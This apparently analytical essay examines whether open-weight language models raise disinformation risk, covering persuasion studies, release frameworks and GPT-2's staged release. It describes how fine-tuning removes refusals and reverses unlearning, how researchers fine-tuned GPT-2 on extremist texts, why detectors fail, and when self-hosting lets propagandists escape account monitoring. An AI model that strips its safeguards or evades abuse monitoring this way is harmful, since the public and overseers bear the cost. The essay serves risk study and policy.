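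Costello and colleagues got a different result with conspiracy theories. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it increased belief by about 4.6 points, down from 11.9. This was partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. But even when the model complied, the effect was a third weaker. Falsehoods probably help more when the claim is false and has little genuine evidence behind it, as with most conspiracy theories, than in ordinary policy disputes, where both sides have real facts to use.

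Even under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief somewhat by selecting accurate but suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker would have little to flag in such a conversation. The rule also does not safeguard a downloaded model, because the operator writes the instructions and can leave the rule out.

Models now persuade better than skilled people do, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

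Speed and length explain much of the models' advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

All the persuasive models in that study were closed. A small open model can also write faster than any person, but the study does not show whether its arguments would be good enough to persuade people. Persuasiveness can vary considerably between models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven closed models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive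 and Grok the least.

### From experiments to real audiences

These experiments pay people to take part in a political conversation, whereas an influence operation has to find an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference that makes. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

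Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users read a whole argument. The study tested only one economic policy, and a covert chatbot might have more chances to persuade on a subject that users raise every day. The 21 points cannot be compared with the figures from the other experiments, which measure average movement on a 100-point scale.

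Most operations on record publish articles and posts, which persuade less than conversations with their targets would. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. The gains from reply-picking were also measured in conversations, so they may not carry over to a network like CopyCop that fills websites with text.

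When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not. An operator who could reach the same people repeatedly might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

Corrections also worked well, at least straight away. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues used a second conversation to correct its false claims, and belief fell below its starting level. In the study of newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a conspiracy theory reduced their willingness to share posts supporting it by 24 percentage points, while arguments in favour had only small or uncertain effects on sharing. Operations that rely on real users to spread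 their stories may therefore gain less from persuasive models than the changes in belief suggest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not led to persuasion in the real world. The public record partly supports this, since most documented operations reached few people, but it is inconclusive because investigators seldom measure whether anyone changed their mind and may miss operations that use self-hosted models. The experiments suggest that propagandists are limited more by access to an audience, which an uncensored or fine-tuned model does not provide, than by how persuasive their model is.

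### How safeguards in the weights fail

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off external filters, so researchers have looked for safeguards built into the weights. The most common is training the model to refuse harmful requests, a behavior that has proved easy to lose.

In an early study of how fine-tuning affects safeguards, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that a few harmful examples were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations may therefore make it easier to misuse without intending to or noticing.

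This happens because fine-tuning trains a model only to do well on the new data. If the data contain no harmful requests, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse them, and the weights behind that tendency can change along with the rest. Anyone who fine-tunes a model and wants to keep its safeguards has to test them again afterwards, and may have to add examples of refusals to the new training data.

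The effects of fine-tuning can also spread from one subject to another. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. The finding doesn't establish whether training on propaganda has similar side effects, but it shows that anyone who fine-tunes a model cannot assume a narrow change will affect only the intended subject.

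Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes harder. During training, the developer generally simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts achieve less. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at most make harmful fine-tuning too laborious for most people. A safeguard may still be worth having if it turns an afternoon's work into a month's. It gives less protection once one skilled person has done the work, since that person can publish the result for everyone else.

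In unlearning, the developer trains a model further after its main training so that it can no longer produce particular knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous virus. The model then fails tests on the subject, but often the knowledge is still there in some form. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Developers can also suppress a concept such as violence in the model's internal workings, but people with the skill to fine-tune the model can often restore it.

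These failures fit the "wrapper" finding by Jain and colleagues. If a developer's safeguard is only a thin layer, someone else can remove it without teaching the model anything new.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model learns from it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without texts on biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. By contrast, fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. The filtered models also did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

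According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Because filtering has to happen early, a developer may learn that it failed only after a long and expensive training run. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need stricter filters.

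Other attempts have done less well. OpenAI filtered some of the data for its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues that found the filter ineffective. Casper and colleagues add that comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. Outsiders can rarely see the details that may determine whether a filter works.

Whether filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues only suspected that it fails for tendencies such as toxicity, but Casper and colleagues reach the same view from a wider set of studies.

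The difference is how much a model would have to learn to get the behaviour back. A model that has never read the facts and procedures for growing a dangerous virus cannot work them out from a few examples. Insulting someone requires only vocabulary, grammar and some idea of what hurts people, which a model picks up from novels and newspapers. A model that can write both a polite reply and a rude one needs few examples to learn which its new user wants. Refusal is similar, since a model that declines to write an article is usually able to write it.

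The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is not sharp. Casper and colleagues also cite research in which filtering failed to give lasting protection on narrow scientific topics, where a model may be able to fill a small gap from what it knows about neighbouring subjects. They regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give the example of computer hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

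Disinformation is hard to filter out of training data. A filter would remove much legitimate persuasive writing too, and disinformation would be difficult to identify because the same sentence can be true one year and false the next. The filter would also have to work in every language the model learns.

The model also doesn't need to know the false story beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. In biology, the user would still have to find that information, which is difficult, but a propagandist already has what the prompt needs. CopyCop's operators gave their models a news article and instructions about whom to praise and whom to condemn, and no filter applied during training could have removed an article that a newspaper had not yet published.

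Training a model to insist on accuracy looks more promising for closed models, as GPT-5.2's behaviour shows. If an open-weight developer did the same, people who used the original model would benefit, including many who reach it through a hosting service. But this tendency, like trained refusals, would be stored in weights that others can adjust. None of these experiments shows that it would survive fine-tuning by someone determined to remove it, and the record of trained refusals suggests that it would not.

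## Ways of reasoning about whether to release

A developer that cannot be sure its safeguards will survive fine-tuning has to assume that some people will use the model without them. Whether to release it anyway depends on what those people can already do with other tools, how much the model would add, and what everyone else would lose if it stayed private. Researchers have proposed several ways to weigh these factors, which differ mainly in what they compare a release with and who bears the burden of proof.

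### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling from computer security into a six-step analysis of marginal risk, and used it to grade seven published studies of misuse. The one study on disinformation, Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), estimated how much propagandists could save by using language models.

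| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Grade for Musser's study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Complete |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | Partial |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm, and how well | Missing |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | Missing |
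| Ease of defence | Whether new or adapted defences could cope with the addition | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Complete |

Six of the seven studies had gaps. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a study with gaps can still be correct, but is not enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk. Evidence published since then fills some of the gaps for disinformation.

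An assessment has to specify the threat, because a state-backed network like CopyCop, which fills hundreds of websites, needs different things from a model than one person with a few fake accounts does. The existing risk is substantial. Propagandists copied, translated and invented stories long before they had language models, and most documented operations now use closed models. It is poorly understood how much any of this changes people's beliefs.

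Companies that run closed models ban abusive accounts, social media platforms remove fake ones, and investigators trace websites through shared servers. Open weights remove only the first of these existing defences.

The added risk from releasing an open model depends on what you compare it with. Compared with having no model, the gain to a disinformation operation is considerable. DCWeekly more than doubled its daily output after it adopted a language model, though that model was closed. Compared with using a closed model, the only documented gain from self-hosting is that no company can close the account. Compared with the open models already in circulation, another of similar quality adds almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues allow any of these baselines, but warn analysts not to assume that a closed release is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

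Some new defences look feasible. Platforms can search for coordinated behaviour whether a person or a model wrote the text, and open models can help build detectors. The main uncertainty is how many disinformation operations run their own models unnoticed. On this evidence, releasing one more ordinary chat model adds little risk of disinformation. The decision would be harder for the first open model that is markedly better at persuading people than its predecessors.

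Assessments of marginal risk are not always reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users were already fine-tuning open image models to depict specific victims and non-experts could easily run the fine-tuned models.

Researchers disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to consider further measures once research has shown a significant marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open an advanced model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks, and they argue that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. Since nobody can measure self-hosted propaganda well, the choice between these two rules may determine the release decision before any analysis begins.

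Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their six steps are not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. The steps include no way to weigh the risks of a model against its benefits or to account for what is lost by withholding it, and they cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When small increases add up

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. In the next year's edition, Bengio and colleagues more cautiously described it as one approach, and objected that small increases from successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each release looked acceptable by itself.

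Suppose a developer refuses any release that would raise expected harm by more than 10%. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each raise expected harm by 5% would all pass, even though together they would raise it by 63%.

To account for small increases in risk that add up across releases, a developer could measure every new model against the tools available on a fixed date, since Kapoor and colleagues permit hypothetical comparisons. Tse and colleagues similarly suggest periodically reviewing whether the cumulative growth in capabilities has changed the threshold for release. Defences can also accumulate. If platforms get better at finding fake accounts, total harm may rise more slowly than the sum of the increases suggests, or even fall.

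A developer might also reply that withholding its model would prevent nothing, because a rival has published one just as good. That may be true for each developer separately, but the risk accumulates as each one releases a model for that reason. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A fixed baseline would show how far the total risk had risen, but no single developer could stop the rise without a common standard.

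### What propagandists pay for text

Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled an operator who needs a certain number of short social media posts and chooses the cheapest way to get them. The total cost of each option is:

- **Writing by hand:** n × w/L
- **Monitored commercial model:** (n/p₁) × (w/(αL) + c + Pλ)
- **Self-hosted open model:** (n/p₂) × (w/(αL) + c) + F

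Here n is the number of usable posts, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each model's drafts that are good enough to use. The chance that the company detects misuse in any one draft is λ, and F is the fixed cost of setting up and fine-tuning the open model. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of the other quantities from these ranges:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 | $5.47 |
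| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5–25 | 15 |
| α | How many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post | 2–10 | 6 |
| c | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006–0.024 | About $0.01 |
| P | Cost of replacing a blocked account | 0.5–2 hours' wages | 1.25 hours' wages |

In this cost model, a person still reads every draft, so labour remains the main expense. Dividing by p, the share of drafts that are usable, accounts for the drafts the operator throws away. If only half are usable, each post requires two drafts and two reviews on average, and carries two chances of detection. The wages and writing speeds come from reporting on Russian troll factories. The reviewing speeds come from studies of programmers using AI tools, which may be a poor guide to propaganda.

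Musser found that a language model starts to save an operator money once about 25% of its drafts are usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. If 75% are usable, the operator saves about $3 million on 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns of that size exist, and Musser estimated from Twitter's published data that actors linked to each of ten countries had posted at least 2 million inauthentic tweets by the end of 2021.

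Monitoring can cancel these savings if the operator's only alternative is writing by hand. If 75% of a model's drafts are usable, the company would need to detect about 4% of drafts to make the model not worth using. But if an open model 90% as reliable as the commercial one is available, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, because the operator would switch to the open model if monitoring added more. (Musser elsewhere gives $740,000 for two models that are closer in quality, with 75% and 70% of drafts usable, but the formula yields only about $100,000 for that pair.) Publishing a good open model therefore makes monitoring less effective for every closed model, including those of other companies.

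Propagandists would almost never save money by training a model from scratch instead of fine-tuning an open one. Musser assumed that training would cost $4.6 million, an estimate for GPT-3, and produce a perfectly reliable model. Even then, an operator would have to produce about 410 million posts before training became cheaper than fine-tuning an open model for $600 and getting usable drafts 85% of the time. One study estimated that the Chinese government produces 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write these, and none of them would recoup the investment. A better public model might also appear before the operator broke even. The models propagandists can run on their own machines therefore depend largely on which ones developers choose to publish.

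### A worked example

This example uses the midpoints in the table and assumes that 85% of drafts are usable with either model and that setting up the open one costs $600. A person who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour costs 36.5 cents per post.

With a model, each draft costs 1 cent to generate and 6.1 cents to review. If 85% of drafts are usable, that comes to 8.3 cents per usable post. If the company detects misuse in one draft in a thousand and replacing the account costs $6.84, monitoring adds 0.8 cents per usable post. An operator who self-hosts the model avoids that charge but has to spread the $600 over all the posts.

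| Usable posts | By hand | Monitored, 0.1% detection | Monitored, 1% detection | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.5 cents | 9.1 cents | 16.4 cents | 14.3 cents |
| 100,000 | 36.5 cents | 9.1 cents | 16.4 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 36.5 cents | 9.1 cents | 16.4 cents | 8.4 cents |

At a 0.1% detection rate, self-hosting becomes the cheapest option after about 75,000 posts, though Musser's average over the random draws was roughly 130,000. Nearly all the saving comes from using a language model at all. For a million posts, switching from handwriting to the monitored model saves about $273,000, and switching from that to self-hosting saves another $7,000.

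How much the open weights matter depends on the detection rate. At 1%, self-hosting saves money after about 7,500 posts. At 3.5%, the monitored model costs as much as writing by hand, so the entire saving of 28 cents per post comes from the open model. Outsiders do not know the true rate. The case of the user with 29 Claude accounts shows that a determined operator can keep going despite bans, but it does not show how many texts each account produced.

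Quality matters almost as much. If only 70% of the self-hosted model's drafts were usable, each post would cost at least 10.1 cents, and the monitored model would stay cheaper at any scale at a 0.1% detection rate. CopyCop had trouble with models that did not follow instructions, which could have cost it more than occasional bans would have.

Since 2023, the clearest change has been in the fixed cost, which cheap open models have lowered. Musser's $600 figure came from an early project that fine-tuned an open model to perform like GPT-3.5. Musser noted then that such costs were falling, and an operator who downloads someone else's uncensored model pays nothing for training. If setup cost only $50, self-hosting would become cheaper than using the monitored model after about 6,200 posts at 0.1% detection. The quality gap has also shrunk. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models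 trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Cheaper computing matters less, since even free text generation would save only 1.2 cents per usable post.

A bigger change would be for the operator to publish every draft unread. Under the same assumptions, the cost would then be about 1 cent with a self-hosted model and 1.7 cents with a monitored one. The chatbot notes left in CopyCop's articles suggest that nobody reads some of them before publication.

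At such prices, writing is hardly an obstacle any more, and other costs matter more. Musser did not model the expense of running fake accounts and reaching an audience, which Kapoor and colleagues think is likely to exceed the cost of writing. Musser also did not account for the value of better quality, such as fluent text in a language the operators barely speak. Some propagandists may not look for the cheapest option. For example, a government department has little reason to replace its writers if it gains status from its headcount.

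### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework by Tse and colleagues deals with the release decision itself. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed it with Z.ai, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules that allow them.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a model on four dimensions:

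- **Deployment environment:** where and under what oversight people will use the model. With open weights this could be anywhere, including settings with no oversight at all.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
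- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible without its safeguards. For open weights, this means the most that a capable adversary could get out of it by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through public education about misinformation.

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and recommend a holistic judgement, which places the model in one of three zones.

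| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by developers and hosting platforms | Stage the release, restrict it to approved users, or offer an API while evaluation continues |
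| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release |

Tse and colleagues argue that the thresholds should be lower for open weights, so that a capability acceptable in a closed model could be too dangerous in an open one. The developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk with filters and account controls. Releasing the weights removes those controls and lets more people misuse the model in more settings. Estimates of the remaining risk are also less certain, because tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

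This argument depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Those safeguards may be considerable for weapons, but several leading closed models readily argued for conspiracy theories when researchers told them to. For disinformation, a closed developer mainly keeps the ability to notice abuse and ban the user. In the worked example, that ability was worth less than a cent per post at a 0.1% detection rate and 28 cents per post at 3.5%. A large gap between the open and closed thresholds therefore makes sense only if monitoring works well.

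Tse and colleagues also see effects in the other direction. Defenders can adapt open models to local needs, and a community that finds threats together might justify raising the thresholds over time. The benefit depends on defenders moving faster than attackers.

### A hypothetical persuasive model

Suppose a developer has an open-weight chat model that runs on a single data-centre processor. In a survey experiment, a nine-minute conversation with the model moves opinion by 12 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o did. The figure for the best open model so far is 9 points. The developer then tries to make the new model more persuasive, as an attacker would, and raises its effect to 14 points.

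These figures describe the enabling capability reasonably well, but only among people paid to talk to a chatbot about politics. No accepted method converts 14 points into expected harm to an election. The model loses much of its conversational advantage if operators use it to write articles, and loses the rest if they cannot find an audience.

The other dimensions are harder to measure. The developer can list the groups that might misuse the model, but doesn't know how many would switch to it from ChatGPT or an older open model. It can imagine the model being used to run fake accounts in a messaging app, but has no usage records to show how likely that is. Resilience has no unit of measurement. A country with trusted public broadcasters and active fact-checkers may cope far better than one where most news arrives through private group chats. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model can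 be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But a public download reaches every country at once, so the developer also has to decide which countries' resilience to consider.

Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every number but choose different zones. One might choose green because closed models are already as persuasive and propagandists have more trouble finding audiences than arguments. The other might choose yellow because no open model has been this persuasive and several countries with weak defences are about to vote. In the yellow zone, the developer could offer the model through an API for a few months and study how people use it before deciding whether to release the weights. The red zone depends on separate red lines for large-scale persuasion, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab set out in a companion framework.

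### Profiling attackers and scaling the tests

Part of that disagreement comes from assessors picturing different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers specify the attacker before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. A profile covers the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon.

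The proposal deals with weapons and cyberattacks, but its attributes also apply to disinformation. CopyCop has its own server, hundreds of websites, state support and years to work, while a lone operator may have one laptop and a few accounts that could be lost at any time. Researchers can learn something about the lone operator from a test in which volunteers spend an afternoon with a chatbot, but very little about CopyCop. For disinformation, infrastructure probably deserves the most attention, since a model helps most where an operator already has a way to reach people. Profiles would also supply figures for the cost model, such as wages and the number of posts. Even with profiles, such tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

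On how much testing to require, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. That burden can be heavy for open-weight models, because a developer has to fine-tune the model to find out what attackers could do with it. Casper and colleagues note that the computing power needed makes such tests especially hard to run across the thousands of models in circulation.

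Tse and colleagues would base the level of evaluation on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them would go through standardised tests, and one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as new training data or the ability to use tools.

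*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the requirements the paper labels PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The paper argues that existing evaluations, designed largely for closed models, miss the distinct risks of open ones.

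Scaling testing to a model's general capability can underestimate the risk of disinformation. The models CopyCop probably used were small and well behind the frontier, so they would have received only the lightest testing. Light testing may still be reasonable if similar models are already widely available, but a small model with an unusual strength, such as fluency in a language that earlier open models handled badly, could add more risk than expected from its overall scores.

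### The danger of concentrated control

Withholding a model can also do harm, because the developer alone then decides what the model may say. Kapoor and colleagues consider this decision important because people increasingly get information through language models, as they do through social media platforms. The developer, or a government pressuring it, could change how the model treats a political question for all its users at once, and outsiders would have no copy of the earlier version to compare it with.

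Such a company would already have the audience that most propagandists lack. The eight-week experiment with covertly slanted chatbots suggests that the effect on each user might be small. But a popular chatbot could reach hundreds of millions of people over several years. If open models of similar quality exist, dissatisfied users can switch to one that the company does not control. It is an advantage here that nobody can recall published weights.

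Relying on a few models also spreads their flaws. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected computers worldwide because so many used the same makers' processors. Open weights help only partly, since many products may build on the same open model and inherit its flaws. They also leave the market for advanced chips just as concentrated, and the few companies that can afford to train leading models still choose which ones to publish.

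*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a compromise in which only the most capable tier of models stays closed. This would preserve many of the benefits of open models, such as local use and independent research. But it would do little about propaganda like CopyCop's, which doesn't need a frontier model, and it would leave a few companies in control of the most persuasive systems.

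These benefits, like the risks, depend on what is already available. If comparable open models already exist, releasing another does little to spread power or to help propagandists. The first open model to approach the frontier has a much larger effect on both, and developers have the least evidence when deciding whether to release it.

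## Release decisions on record, from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld most of it for fear of what people might write with it. OpenAI had little evidence on which to base this decision. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and was trained on 8 million web pages. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

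OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that models like GPT-2 could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI expected such tools to make disinformation campaigns cheaper. It published the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and withheld the others, along with the training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and knew other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish.

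### GPT-2's four stages

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2. It would publish the model's versions one at a time, from smallest to largest, and study how people used those already out before publishing the next. The process took nine months.

| Stage | Version published | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
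| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A six-month report and a template contract for sharing unpublished models |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI itself decided when to release each version of GPT-2. In May 2019, it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each version, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one, but thought that many others could already train an equivalent.

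OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed the output, while those at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined its use by extremists, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin detection. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers in such arrangements may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose the testers instead of the developer. OpenAI chose its own partners, although they did report unwelcome findings.

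### What the partners found

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman, then at OpenAI, and colleagues including Miles Brundage describe the partners' work on GPT-2. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions, kept the three or four most readable, and asked people whether they were credible. People found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rating for the real article.

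Choosing the best drafts imitates a propagandist who has time to read them. In a second study, Kreps and McCain used a script to discard obvious failures and showed readers a wider range of the remaining articles. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story sounded plausible. The studies measured whether people found an article credible, but not whether it changed their opinions.

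OpenAI treated the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, and it shows how much the baseline matters. OpenAI compared the full model with one it had published three months earlier. The increase would have been more than four times as large against the 355-million-parameter version, the largest OpenAI had published before August.

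The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, collected manifestos, speeches, magazines and political books representing white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection. This would now count as malicious fine-tuning. They then had each copy write about 50 texts on the greatest danger facing the world. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that grouped the texts by topic separated the ideologies fairly cleanly. The copies sometimes strayed from their ideologies, as when the white-supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one manifesto had set out such arguments in order to rebut them.

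The experiment showed that people could use a modest collection of texts to make a public model write from a political viewpoint. The researchers measured word choice and topics but had only planned a survey of readers, so they did not establish whether the output would recruit anyone.

### The limits of detection

OpenAI hoped that software might catch machine-written text that readers missed. Its best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half of the samples were machine-written. On a platform where machine-written text is much rarer, most of the posts flagged at that accuracy could be human. Suppose 10,000 of a million social media posts come from a model, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so more than four out of five flags would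 be mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one flag in eleven would be wrong. In its August report, OpenAI said that a working system would probably need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%.

Fine-tuning made detection even harder. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76%. The Middlebury team found that an outside detector missed most of the text from its extremist copies, though it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The team argued that such a detector could still expose an operation as a whole. If it wrongly flags one human text in a thousand, a website with 20 flags among 1,000 articles is suspicious, even though no single flag proves much.

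OpenAI expected investigators to rely more on information about accounts, such as shared internet addresses and the timing of posts, than on the text. Investigators have since traced CopyCop in a similar way.

### Why OpenAI published anyway

By November OpenAI knew that readers found GPT-2's articles credible, that people could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and that detectors were not good enough to rely on. It still published the full model, for other reasons.

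Nobody seemed to be misusing the smaller versions of GPT-2. OpenAI had watched public forums with a history of disinformation or hate campaigns and found some talk of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do either. Most of the people discussing it understood little about the technology, and interest had faded by May. Programmers were using the model to complete code, and others were using it to correct grammar and write poetry.

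Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish a copy after talking to other researchers, but two at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that replication was possible. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI went ahead with its last stage partly to give others a complete example of staged release.

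The evidence about misuse was the weakest of these grounds. Forums could reveal misuse by amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups, the most likely to misuse the model, were the hardest to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2. The absence of visible misuse was therefore good evidence about spammers but not about intelligence services.

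People criticised OpenAI mainly for withholding the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academic specialists in language software disapproved. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right but objected to hinting at dangers without evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

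The public record does not show the predicted flood of GPT-2 propaganda. DCWeekly's operators began using AI almost four years after GPT-2's full release, and credited the closed GPT-3. Solaiman and colleagues partly foresaw this in 2019, when they wrote that consistent, convincing output still required a lot of human supervision, and that the larger threat would come when someone offered unskilled users a simple interface for producing text in bulk. OpenAI later offered such an interface, and most documented operations have used one.

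### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

In May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but built to write fake news. A user could enter a headline and an author's name and get a matching article. Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, and its makers found that people could rate its articles as more plausible than human-written propaganda.

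Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built the fake-news generator Grover, argued that releasing such a model would help defenders. They reasoned that a model that writes fake news has learned the statistical patterns of machine-written news, so it should be good at recognising them. In their tests, the largest version of Grover identified articles by Grover models with 92% accuracy. They still held back the large versions at first, studied how attackers might use them, and gave other researchers early access.

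OpenAI agreed that releasing a generator helps defenders but replied that it also helps attackers, and that no detector is foolproof. In its own experiments, a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that reads text but is not designed to write it, consistently outperformed one based on a GPT-2 model of similar size. This weakens the technical argument for release, because it suggests that defenders need many examples of the generator's writing rather than the generator itself. A developer can publish those examples while keeping the weights, as OpenAI did in May.

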